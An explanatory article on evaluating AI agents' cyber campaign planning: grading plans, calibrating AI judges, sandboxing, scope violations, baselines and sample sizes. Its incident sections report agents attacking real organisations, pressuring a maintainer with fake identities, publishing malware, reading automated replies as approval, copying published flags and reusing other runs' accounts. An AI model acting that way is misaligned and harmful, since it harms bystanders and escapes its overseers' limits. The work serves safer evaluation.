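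Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues don't claim to have shown that a higher score means a better analysis. Showing this would require experts to read whole briefs alongside the documents and rate the briefs. There is also no human score for comparison, because nobody asked human planners to write briefs.

### Comparing two plans blind

Instead of awarding marks, graders can read two plans for the same brief without knowing who wrote them and pick the better one. A strict grader and a lenient one may then agree, even if they would have given the plans very different marks. The *Bradley–Terry model* turns these choices into a scale by giving each planner a strength, here *a* and *b*:

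P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

The difference in strength between two plans is the natural logarithm of the odds that one beats the other. If A beats B 70 percent of the time, the difference is ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85. If B also beats C 70 percent of the time, the differences add up to 1.69, and the model predicts that A will beat C about 84 percent of the time. A very different result would suggest that a single scale can't describe the plans. For example, graders might prefer A to B because it is faster, B to C because it is quieter, and C to A because it is simpler.

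Strengths estimated from small samples are very imprecise. Fourteen wins in 20 comparisons is also 70 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in strength runs from about −0.2 to 2.0, so A might be slightly worse.

Removing the names may not be enough to make a comparison blind, since graders can recognize an AI system by the layout or phrasing of its plans. Giving every plan the same template and word limit helps. Military researchers ran a similar comparison to evaluate CADET, a planning tool. Kott and colleagues liken the experiment to the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. A planner using CADET worked much faster than a human staff and produced plans of comparable quality.

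A plan can also win every comparison just because the others are bad. Including an expert's plan and one with a known fatal flaw gives the scale fixed reference points. If graders don't reliably reject the flawed plan, their other choices deserve little trust.

### What expert approval is worth

Sarjakivi and Moilanen's study of NATO's Locked Shields 2025 exercise shows how limited a comparison with experts can be. In the study, AI agents planned the defense that 17 human teams had carried out. The researchers combined five agent designs with three models (GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1) and kept one plan from each of the 15 combinations. Three experts rated each plan from 1 to 10 and answered yes, partly or no to whether it could be carried out and whether its priorities and staffing were reasonable.

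The best agent design scored 7 out of 10 overall and 80 percent for whether the plan could be carried out. With only three experts grading, one expert changing a "yes" to a "partly" moves a plan's percentage by 17 points. Sarjakivi and Moilanen describe the experts' assessments as relatively cohesive but give no measure of their agreement. The experts didn't rate the human plans, so we can't tell whether 7 is better or worse than a typical human team would have scored.

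The AI plans also organized people differently from the human ones. The team had a flat structure in 93 percent of the AI plans, whereas over 81 percent of the human teams had operations leaders between the commander and the squad leaders. This may be because the agents chose much smaller teams, which need fewer layers. Sarjakivi and Moilanen suggest that the models learned from old data, as teams in the exercise have grown more than tenfold in ten years. The researchers say that no single right answer exists, so a difference from the human plans isn't necessarily a mistake.

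Experts can also agree on a plan that doesn't work. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested expert approval of research proposals by having people carry them out. The study randomly assigned each of 43 researchers a proposal written by either a human expert or an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each on the projects, and other experts then reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas came from.

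| Average effectiveness score (1–10) | Before execution | After execution |
|---|---|---|
| Human proposals | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| AI proposals | 6.00 | 4.13 |

The AI proposals had a significant lead before they were carried out but ended up behind, although with only 43 projects the final difference wasn't statistically significant. For most measures, scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated. Once the reviewers could see the results, they considered more factors and found weaknesses they had missed in the proposals.

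These were research ideas from an older model, and a cyber plan may be easier or harder to judge on paper. But the same thing could easily happen with cyber plans, because a grader who reads that a login opens the archive can't tell whether it does. Experts who learned from the same known campaigns may also share mistaken beliefs about what works. An evaluator can check the experts' judgments by carrying out a random sample of plans, including some they disliked, since otherwise nobody will find out which good plans they rejected.

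### When an AI model is the grader

Expert time is expensive, so evaluators often use an AI judge. These judges have well-known biases, some of which have faded. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, compared two language models from 2024 with five from 2026 by having each choose between pairs of answers. The researchers then changed something that shouldn't matter and counted how many more verdicts changed than when they repeated the question unaltered. They subtracted the changes seen on repeats because judges also change some verdicts by chance, as in Epstein's wargame.

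Swapping the order of the answers changed 37% and 21% of the older models' verdicts, but at most 6% of the newer ones'. All five newer judges were less likely to favor the better answer when it was padded, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewarded padding. Emotional language and citations still swayed the newer judges. The citations were invented, and some were implausible, so the judges may have been right to distrust them.

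The study also covered eight *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99 to 42 percent. The models' probabilities helped somewhat to spot unreliable verdicts. In most tests, 30 percent of verdicts with a probability below 0.6 changed, compared with 3 percent of those above 0.9. But a change of tone, or a citation added to the better answer, reversed even confident verdicts.

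Formatting can matter too. *Judging the Judges* (2026) warns that judges' stylistic preferences could disadvantage models that learned from text with less formatting.

The evidence on whether judges favor their own work is mixed. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that models that judge both text and images tended to score their own answers higher. In MA-Bench, no judge favored its own developer's models by more than 0.03 on a scale where a perfect brief scores 1. MA-Bench's narrow questions may leave less room for favoritism than a general request for a score.

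Combining several judges helps somewhat. In one of Gao and colleagues' tests, individual models' rankings on each question had an average correlation of 0.02 to 0.31 with human rankings, and the best combined ranking reached 0.37. But the human rankings described the models' overall quality, so some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between questions.

### Calibrating the judge on human grades

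Before relying on an AI judge, an evaluator should compare its grades with those of several people who have graded the same plans independently. MA-Bench did this with four trained planners and 190 verdicts. It measured agreement with *kappa*, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. The planners' average kappa with one another was only 0.43, so they often disagreed about whether a brief met a requirement.

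The judge, GPT-5.6, had an average kappa of 0.40 with individual planners, slightly below the planners' 0.43 with each other. Its kappa with the planners' majority view was higher, at 0.54, but this doesn't show that the judge was more reliable than the planners, because the majority view leaves out the 26 verdicts on which they split evenly. *PRBench* (2025), which used rubrics for other professional work, also found that two of three AI judges agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

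An overall agreement figure can hide poor agreement on one kind of question. On the 22 most serious mistakes in the MA-Bench sample, the judge's kappa with the majority was only 0.21. If the answers are taken at face value, the judge found the mistake in 45 percent of cases and the planners in 9 percent. Confusing wording was part of the problem, because a "pass" on these items meant that the brief had made the mistake. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues corrected 13 items before the main test, but the counts of serious mistakes still deserve less trust than the scores for coverage. In *AdaPlanBench* (2026), AI judges graded plans on eight criteria, and their exact agreement with humans was lowest on physical plausibility and effectiveness, both of which matter a great deal in a cyber plan.

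An evaluator could calibrate a judge for cyber plans as follows:

1. Have at least three experts grade the same plans, including strong and weak ones by both humans and AI systems.
2. Choose the judge and its instructions using some of these plans, and measure agreement on the rest.
3. Report agreement separately for each criterion, alongside the experts' agreement with one another.
4. Change only the order, length, tone or citations, for both the better and the worse plan in a pair, and count the changed verdicts.
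5. Keep the judge and its instructions fixed for every system tested.

Evaluators can also use the human grades to correct a judge's average. Suppose the judge passes 90 percent of the items that experts pass and 20 percent of those they fail, and it passes 55 percent of a new system's items. If *p* is the share that experts would pass, then 0.9*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.55, which gives *p* = 0.5. This works only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the new system's plans, so experts should still grade a few of them. Even then, the corrected figure only estimates the experts' grades, and *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) rightly treats agreement with human labels as "a noisy target rather than as ground truth".

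### A scoring sheet with four separate results

An evaluator who combines these methods should keep feasibility, value, robustness and calibration apart. With the price worth 100 points, the two plans for attacking the law firm might produce this sheet:

| | Main evidence | Plan 1 | Plan 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Precondition check of every branch | All branches valid | One fallback needs a login that it never obtains |
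| Value | Average points on the network as described | 90 | 65 |
| Robustness | Average points after a password reset | 10 | 55 |
| Calibration | Each planner's Brier score on the same 40 branches | 0.31 | 0.17 |

Evaluators can report experts' grades next to the program's results. Grades for "feasible" and "complete" belong with feasibility, and grades for "adequate" and "acceptable" with value. "Distinguishable" fits best with robustness, because a fallback that really differs from the main route is more likely to survive a change in the network. Evaluators should record whether a person or an AI judge gave each grade and how well the graders agreed.

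The sheet has no overall winner because the better plan depends on the attacker's situation. Plan 1 is better for a group that knows the law firm never resets its passwords. Plan 2 is probably better for a group that knows little about the firm, though its broken fallback would need repair. Plan 1's poor calibration makes its fragility worse, because a planner that overestimates its chances is likely to notice too late that the passwords have changed. An evaluator who has to publish a single ranking should fix the weights before seeing any plans and report whether other reasonable weights would reverse the order.

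## Keeping tests contained and scoring respect for scope

An agent that carries out its plan, rather than only writing it, may choose a target that isn't part of the test. The *scope* of a test is the set of systems and actions it authorizes. To keep agents within scope, evaluators use a *sandbox*, which AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes as an isolated environment for testing and monitoring AI behavior.

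A test that lets an agent choose its own targets needs a stricter sandbox than a test with a fixed target. When the target is a single machine, the evaluator can block every other connection and treat any attempt to reach another machine as a warning sign. An agent that has to find its own targets must look at many machines, so the evaluator can't block or flag that behavior without ruining the test. If the sandbox is connected to the internet, a real company may look like an excellent target to the agent. In the bridge example, the agent might find a real law firm with a similar name and weaker defenses.

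### AISI's 122 runs

Between July 25 and 28, 2026, agents in an AISI test acted against real people and organizations. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models and 122 runs. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

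Both of Sol's actions came from one run, so Mythos 5 crossed the line in 9 of its 43 runs and Sol in 1 of its 35. These rates aren't reliable because the runs affected one another through the internet, which an evaluator can't reset between runs the way they can reset a range. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts and files.

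AISI had provided internet access so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the models' *cyber classifiers*, the filters that developers use to block misuse. OpenAI says the prompt listed the networks agents could attack and several systems they couldn't, but didn't explain how they could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe no solution existed within scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models toward breaking rules. But some agents broke rules even when they had instructions for the intended solution, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation.

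AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of a security alert. By then the unsanctioned activity had been going on for up to three days. The alert came from general monitoring of data leaving AISI's systems, because AISI had no real-time monitoring designed for the evaluation.

### Anthropic's three organizations

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its evaluation runs for similar behavior. It reported on July 30, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations in six of those runs. All six were capture-the-flag tasks in environments built by Irregular. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the machines connected. The prompt also set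 no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

Two of the three incidents began when Claude couldn't reach its intended target. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 instead attacked a real company in four runs because the company's web address matched the fictional target's name. In the other, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 alternatives and broke into one. A test with a fixed target had become one in which the model could choose among real companies. In the third incident, Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company the model didn't know existed. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes another case of mistaken internet access in an Irregular test, in which OpenAI models broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional target.

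The three Claude models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 eventually recognized that its target was real in all four runs but continued anyway. Mythos 5 considered the possibility early but convinced itself otherwise. The research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic rightly warns against treating this as a controlled comparison. The prompt also made the mistake more likely, because an agent that believes everything around it is simulated has little reason to stop.

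In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of *alignment*, meaning a model's tendency to behave as its developers intend. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* treats Anthropic's later review as a correction of that assessment. In that review, Anthropic counted a fourth incident, with the same partner and misconfiguration. Claude also checked 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and found no other cases of similar or worse severity. AISI also published a follow-up in October that examined "alignment failures" in its own incident. Both kinds of failure probably contributed, but evaluators can fix the operational ones themselves.

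### Measuring violations in a full simulation

An evaluator can test respect for scope without endangering anyone by simulating the outside world too. AISI reported results from such a test on September 28. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* says the sandbox had no internet access and the model began with a summary of earlier failed attempts. AISI recorded whether the model carried out a *supply-chain attack*, which reaches a target through software the target relies on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with its cyber classifiers off completed such an attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2 percent of runs. The figure was 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

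The two percentages are consistent with 14 and 3 runs out of 48. If those are the true counts, the 95 percent confidence intervals run from about 18 to 43 percent for Astra and from 2 to 17 percent for Sol. The evaluator placed the models in a situation where earlier attempts had already failed, so neither percentage estimates how often the models would leave the scope in an ordinary test.

These results mainly measure what a model tends to do when a forbidden route is available, which is separate from how well it plans. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* points out that a model can be dangerous or misaligned without being both. Similarly, a model may plan well using only permitted routes, or plan badly and attack a forbidden target that leads nowhere. A single score for planning and respect for scope would let clever plans make up for broken rules. It makes more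 sense to give no planning credit for a flag that the agent obtained outside the scope, and to record the violation separately.

The rate of completed attacks does include some skill, though:

share of runs with a completed attack = share with an attempt × share of attempts that succeed

If both models attempted an attack in 40 percent of runs, and Astra succeeded in 73 percent of its attempts and Sol in 16 percent, Astra would complete attacks in about 29 percent of runs and Sol in about 6 percent. Those rates are close to the reported figures, so a difference in skill alone could produce the gap. Such a difference is plausible, since Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that Astra did better than Sol on easy, medium and hard challenges. But skill probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because AISI also found that Astra engaged in a range of unsanctioned activities at a higher rate.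 Reporting attempts and completed attacks separately would show how much of the gap comes from skill and how much from the tendency to attempt attacks.

The tendency also depends on the setting. In tests of web browsing and office work, OpenAI found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticizes OpenAI's launch announcement for omitting contrary independent findings. Both sets of results can be correct, because a model may stay within limits during office work and exceed them when it is stuck on a hacking task. A good score on browsing and office tests is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave on hacking tasks.

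A low rate of violations doesn't necessarily indicate restraint either. GPT-5.5 may have respected the limits, or it may never have noticed the forbidden route. As with the sponsor's ban in the wargame, the evaluator can find out by allowing the same target in half of the runs. With invented results for the law firm, three agents might compare like this:

| Agent | Attacks the firm when it is in scope | Attacks the firm when it is out of scope | Most likely explanation |
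|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 2% | Sees the route and respects the limit |
| 2 | 70% | 30% | Sees the route and often ignores the limit |
| 3 | 3% | 2% | Rarely considers the route at all |

Agents 1 and 3 have the same rate of violations, but only agent 1 has shown restraint.

Evaluators should count requests for permission separately. Astra often asked before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never asked, which is worse than asking. But the reply was ambiguous, since "use your best judgment" could reasonably mean that the decision is up to the agent. A clear refusal would make the test fairer and let the evaluator count how often the agent goes ahead anyway.

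### Choices to make before the first run

The safest way to provide outside services is to simulate them. A test of target choice needs material for the agent to search, such as company websites, news items and job advertisements, and may also need tools for the agent to download. The evaluator can put copies of these on a network with no internet connection and give the fictional companies names that no real organization uses. AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access instead of granting it by default.

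Someone also has to check that the network is really closed. In Anthropic's incidents, Claude reached the internet through a connection that was already open, and Anthropic lists careful validation of every internet path among the measures that could have prevented them. The sandbox itself may also have weaknesses. OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. AISI has published SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark of whether agents can break out of sandboxes, so evaluators can study this risk before running a dangerous test.

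The task should have a solution within the scope, and the prompt should not suggest otherwise. AISI is adding checks for both. Tests of when to give up are an exception, because they need some impossible tasks. On those, the evaluator can give full marks for the answer "there is no permitted route". Such tasks should run only in a full simulation, given what AISI observed when agents believed they had no legitimate way forward.

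An explicit scope defines what the agent may attack and what it may use only for information or tools. Without one, a score for respecting scope means little, because the agent had no rule to break. Anthropic thinks Claude probably wouldn't have used the internet at all if its prompt had clearly listed the systems in and out of scope. Tests still need isolation even when the instructions are clear. After AISI rewrote its simulation's instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets.

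Live monitoring lets an evaluator intervene during a run instead of discovering damage afterward. OpenAI introduced monitors for Astra that read the model's written reasoning during training and evaluation and can trigger a security response to interrupt risky activity. By October 1, AISI had added real-time monitoring, tightened internet controls and changed its evaluation design, and was able to resume most of its testing.

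The evaluator should also write stop rules in advance, and the rules can differ for simulated and real systems. If an agent attacks a simulated bystander, letting it continue shows whether it would complete the attack, ask for permission or turn back. Any contact with a real outside system should end the run. It should also end all other runs of the same evaluation, because AISI's agents passed accounts and files to one another. The evaluator can't leave the decision to stop to the agent, because Opus 4.7 continued after it had recognized a real target.

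### What isolation costs

A closed test may underestimate an agent that would benefit from current information or from a tool that nobody thought to copy into the test environment. The agent may also notice that its surroundings are artificial and behave differently, which AISI considers the main limitation of its September simulation. It is hard to hide from an agent that it is being tested. In an AISI experiment in April, an agent in a sandbox identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its human operators was, despite countermeasures. Agents can also mistake a real environment for an artificial one, as Mythos 5 did when it took the real date, in 2026, as proof that the real internet was staged.

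The loss of realism from isolation seems worth accepting in tests of target choice. The agent has to weigh clues about value, risk and cost, and a designer can write those clues without giving it access to a real company. Isolation does more harm to tests of technical skill, where the agent has to deal with the quirks of real software, though evaluators can often install that software in the sandbox. Live internet access also makes results harder to compare, because websites change between runs and agents may find what earlier agents left behind.

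### Who may see the plans and scenarios

A test of campaign planning can produce material that would help an attacker, such as a detailed plan that worked on a realistic network. The evaluator should therefore keep real organizations out of the scenarios and limit who can read the full plans and transcripts. If outside testers are involved, their access to the model also needs attention. A RUSI (2026) paper, based on workshops with 39 experts, presents an Access–Risk Matrix and ways to reduce the risks of giving third parties access to advanced AI.

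Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. CTFExplorer gives a wrong efficiency figure for Gemini, and readers can tell only because it also reports the numbers behind that figure. AISI reviews transcripts by hand to check that cheating hasn't inflated its published capability results. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated without being caught, but outsiders who can't read the transcripts can't verify this.

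Confidential review by an independent organization partly makes up for withholding test details from the public. To protect the organizations involved, Anthropic initially planned to publish only one lightly redacted transcript, but it was discussing having METR, an independent evaluation organization, review all of them. According to noze, the fourth incident, which the first search had missed, came to light while Anthropic was gathering material for METR. An evaluator can similarly show the full scenarios and transcripts to a trusted reviewer and publish the scoring rules and a harmless sample task. It can also publish each model's number of attempts, completed attacks, permission requests and stopped runs, since these counts don't reveal how any attack worked.

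## Checking that a score reflects planning

If an agent reaches its goal in 6 of 10 runs, good planning could explain the result, but so could technical skill, a large token budget, a leaked answer or luck. Evaluators can test these explanations by comparing the agent with simpler alternatives and by examining how it succeeded.

### Baselines

| Baseline | What it suggests if the agent does no better |
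|---|---|
| Random choice among the possible moves | The agent isn't planning, or the task doesn't need it |
| A simple fixed rule, such as trying the nearest machine first | The agent's judgment adds nothing to the rule |
| A classical planner with the same facts | The agent doesn't improve on a mechanical search |
| Human experts with the same brief, tools and time | The agent has no advantage over skilled people |
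| The same executor with a different plan | The agent's plan made little difference |

A language model that chooses its own planning method can do worse than a fixed rule. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) let three models choose among four planning methods, such as writing a fixed plan or dividing the work among several agents. On all four benchmarks, which covered web browsing, programming and simulated household tasks, every model's choices did worse than always using the single best method. That baseline benefits from hindsight, because the best method is known only after all four have run. A fairer comparison would pick the rule on one set of tasks and test it on another.

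Wang and colleagues compared CHECKMATE, which uses a classical planner, with Claude Code keeping its own plan in a structured file. They had Claude Code update the file after every command and use it to work out the next step. CHECKMATE was still cheaper, faster and more consistent.

A baseline can also show differences that a count of solved tasks misses. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026) tested several agent designs on 30 capture-the-flag tasks and found they differed in efficiency and consistency rather than in whether they solved the tasks. A design with a planner, an executor and an evaluator was the most cost-efficient. When the researchers ran a model several times, they counted a task as solved if any run solved it. This hides inconsistency, because an agent that solves a task 20 percent of the time has a 67 percent chance of solving it at least once in five runs.

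### One executor, two plans

The most direct test of planning is to give the same executor different plans. Suppose agents X and Y each write a plan for every network in a test, and each agent then carries out both plans. With invented success rates, the results might be:

| | X carries it out | Y carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| X's plan | 30% | 50% |
| Y's plan | 35% | 55% |

An ordinary test gives each agent only its own plan, so it would produce only the 30 percent and 55 percent scores. The full table shows that Y's plans add 5 points whoever carries them out, and Y's technical skill adds 20. Y is the better planner, but planning explains only a fifth of its lead. Real results may be less clear. If Y's plans helped only when Y carried them out, they would suit Y's skills without being better plans in general.

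When two agents differ in several ways, comparing their scores tells us little about which difference mattered. *Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of the penetration-testing agent PentestGPT on three practice machines. In the older version, Kimi K2.5 proposed commands and a person ran them. The newer version used Claude Opus 4.8 without a person and solved all three machines, including two that the older one never finished. The model, harness, autonomy and memory all differed, so the researchers don't claim to know what caused the gap.

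Lovelace and colleagues then tested memory separately by giving agents in both versions a record of what they had already explored, and neither version did better. In the newer version, the agents hadn't been losing earlier findings, so they didn't need the record. In the older version's stalled runs, the agents had the evidence for a way forward but never turned it into a specific attack. The researchers suspect poor planning, though an agent that lacked the technical knowledge to use the evidence could leave a similar log.

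*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) reviewed 28 systems and separated failures that better tools fix from failures that persist. The researchers attribute the persistent failures to agents' inability to judge a task's difficulty while working on it. Their agent compromised 4 of 5 machines in a Windows test network, compared with 2 for earlier systems. It has both better tools and a better planning method, so that comparison alone doesn't show which helped.

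*Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) uses a cleaner design to test planning in web browsing. A planner was given the task and a picture of the starting page, and wrote one plan. An executor was then given the plan and up to 30 actions to complete the task. The researchers let the planner's output vary but made the executor as predictable as possible, so that differences in success would come from the plans.

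Swapping plans works only if the executor follows them, and many executors don't. When Oota and colleagues gave a plan to a general-purpose executor, it completed the steps in order in 12 to 68 percent of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. It followed longer plans less often. On the household tasks, Google's Gemma-4-26B followed about half of its plans with four or five steps, 5 percent of those with six or seven, and none of those with eight or more. Executors built to enforce the chosen planning method raised success on these tasks from 48 to 92 percent.

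A plan-swapping test should therefore record how much of each plan the executor followed. Analyzing only the runs in which it followed the whole plan would introduce a new bias, because those runs would mostly have short plans.

Some harnesses already separate planning from execution. In *D-CIPHER* (2025), a planner delegates tasks to executors, sees only their summaries, and is the only agent that can submit a flag or give up. An evaluator could replace the planner and keep the executors, though this wouldn't fully isolate planning because the planner can also run commands itself.

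Oota and colleagues also ran every planning method on every task, which shows how much choosing well could improve the score. Suppose an evaluator tries three plans on ten networks. The best single plan works on five networks (50 percent), and at least one plan works on eight (80 percent), so choosing a plan for each network can add at most 30 percentage points. Each plan needs several runs per network, because luck also creates a gap. If two equally good plans each worked half the time at random, at least one would work in 75 percent of single tries, even though choosing between them could not improve the score.

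### How many runs, and on how many networks

Ten runs give a very imprecise estimate of an agent's true success rate. On The Last Ones, the earlier version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 runs and the newer version in 6 of 10. The *Wilson interval* is a standard way to calculate the range of true rates that fit a small sample. At the 95 percent level, it runs from 11 to 60 percent for the earlier version and from 31 to 83 percent for the newer one. Two agents with the same true rate of 45 percent would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time in ten runs each.

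To plan a test, an evaluator can estimate the number of runs each agent needs:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and 0.84 gives the test 80 percent *power*, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 30 and 45 percent:

n ≈ 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.2475) / 0.15² ≈ 160

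GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy had a median cost of $168. At that price, 160 runs would cost about $27,000 per agent. Detecting the 5-point difference between X's and Y's plans would take far more runs, nearly 1,400 per plan if X carried out both.

These calculations treat the runs as independent samples of whatever the evaluator wants to measure. A hundred runs on one network are good evidence about that network, but they may all depend on whether the agent notices the same password. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on average, and its success rate varies between networks with a standard deviation of 30 points. An evaluator could divide 160 runs in several ways:

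| Networks | Runs on each | Typical error in the estimated average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 30 points |
| 16 | 10 | 8 points |
| 160 | 1 | 4 points |

More runs on the single network would hardly reduce the 30-point error, because nearly all of it comes from the choice of network. Reducing it takes more networks, and they have to pose different problems. RangeBench reuses each attack chain in four networks, so an evaluator should treat those four as related. Testing both agents on the same networks also helps when comparing them, since a hard network then lowers both scores.

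### What a larger token budget changes

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from AISI, measured how scores change as models process more tokens. In its cyber tests, ten models attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks with up to 50 million tokens per run, and five models attempted The Last Ones with up to 100 million. Each model had five runs per task and received feedback on whether it had finished, but not on whether it was making progress.

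All ten models were still improving at the budget limit on the capture-the-flag tasks, as were three of the five on The Last Ones. Of the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had leveled off at a low score and Mythos Preview at a high one. Newer models solved more of the capture-the-flag tasks, solved them more consistently, and used fewer tokens on those they could solve. Testing with a single small budget can therefore understate progress between generations.

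"Still improving" is a lenient label, though. McFadyen and colleagues apply it to any model that gains at least 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, measured over the second half of the budget. On The Last Ones, one extra step in one of the five runs would be enough. On the capture-the-flag tasks, it would take two extra solutions in 355 runs. A model with this label was still improving at least slightly, but a larger budget might not help it much.

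The study recommends reporting scores across a range of budgets and comparing models at the same ones. This is especially important for planning, because the ranking can reverse. With invented results:

| Tokens per run | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 40% | 25% |
| 100 million | 45% | 70% |

Y is more dangerous in the hands of an attacker who can afford 100 million tokens. X may be better at prioritizing, because it gets further on the small budget. Evaluators should use the large budget to measure the most an agent can achieve, and mainly the small one to measure how well it chooses.

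An agent's score also depends on how it can spend its tokens. On five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that shared the same total budget, and counted a success if any attempt worked. The ten attempts did better on average on all five benchmarks. The gain was 19 points on difficult exam questions, but only 3 to 6 points on tasks where the model worked in a persistent software environment. This scoring is realistic only if failed attempts are harmless. In the bridge example, the first failure might alert the law firm and spoil the other nine attempts.

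### How the agent got the flag

A correct flag doesn't show whether the agent attacked the target to get it. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 tasks from four benchmarks. All the models used the D-CIPHER harness and could spend up to $3 per attempt. A program found where the flag first appeared in each log, and AI judges looked for an earlier step that actually attacked the target. People reviewed the cases in which the flag first appeared in the model's own reasoning.

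The agents recovered 1,056 flags:

| What the log showed | Share of flags |
|---|---|
| The agent carried out an attack before the flag appeared | 72.9% |
| The agent worked the flag out by reasoning that a person confirmed | 10.9% |
| Neither | 16.2% |

Most of the unsupported flags were the test designers' fault. In 151 cases, they had left the flag where the agent could read it without an attack. The agent remembered the flag or found it in an outside source in only 17 cases. In one of these, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach its target, so it found the organizers' published solution and copied the flag. In another, DeepSeek V4 Pro couldn't download the file it needed but remarked that the task was well known and still produced the flag.

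Counting only flags that followed an attack lowered each model's score by 17.4 to 22.6 percent. These are probably percentage points, since 27 percent of all flags no longer counted. The models' rankings before and after had a correlation of 0.60, so their order changed noticeably, although six models are too few to measure this precisely. In a sample of 92 cases, security researchers agreed with 93.5 percent of the verdicts that an attack had taken place and 86.7 percent of the verdicts that the agent had read the flag without an attack.

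An agent can deserve credit for planning even when it takes a shortcut. If it finds the bid price in a folder the law firm left open to the public, it has planned well, because a real attacker could do the same. It should get no credit for finding the price in the evaluator's setup files, which a real attacker wouldn't have. Before the test, the evaluator should decide which shortcuts exist in the setting the test represents and close the others.

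The evaluator also has to decide how to score runs in which the model cheats. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated those runs. Counting them as failures lowers the estimate, and counting them as successes raises it. Discarding them can also bias the estimate upward if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, because this removes tasks it would have failed. Publishing the result under each treatment shows readers how much the estimate depends on the choice.

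### Memorized scenarios and suspected tests

A model that has read about a scenario may recall the attack route instead of planning one. All three machines in Lovelace and colleagues' main comparison have public walkthroughs, and the researchers acknowledge that the models may have learned from them. Milner and colleagues cite CTFusion, a benchmark on which agents solved 14.4 percent of reused tasks but 6.3 percent of tasks from live competitions. Some of that gap may be because the live tasks were harder. Giving another agent web search raised its score from 12.6 to 24.1 percent, and several of the flags it submitted came from published solutions.

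New scenarios are the best protection against recall, but an evaluator can also test for it directly, for example by removing the evidence. If an agent chooses among four equally likely targets without any useful clues, it should pick the best one about 25 percent of the time. If it does so 60 percent of the time, it has either seen the scenario before or noticed something the designer didn't mean to reveal, such as the best target always having the longest description.

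Answers can also leak from one run to the next. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model save time and money by building on what another model had already done to the target. They discuss this as something a real attacker could do, but it gives the second model an unfair advantage in a comparison of planners.

An agent that suspects it is being tested can score too high or too low. It may assume that a route exists and keep going when a real attacker would give up, or distrust an easy target because tests often have decoys. It may also hold back or refuse. An evaluator can search the logs for remarks about being tested, but simply comparing the runs that contain them with the rest can be misleading. An agent that is stuck may be more likely to wonder whether the situation is real, so the suspicion could be a result of failing rather than its cause.

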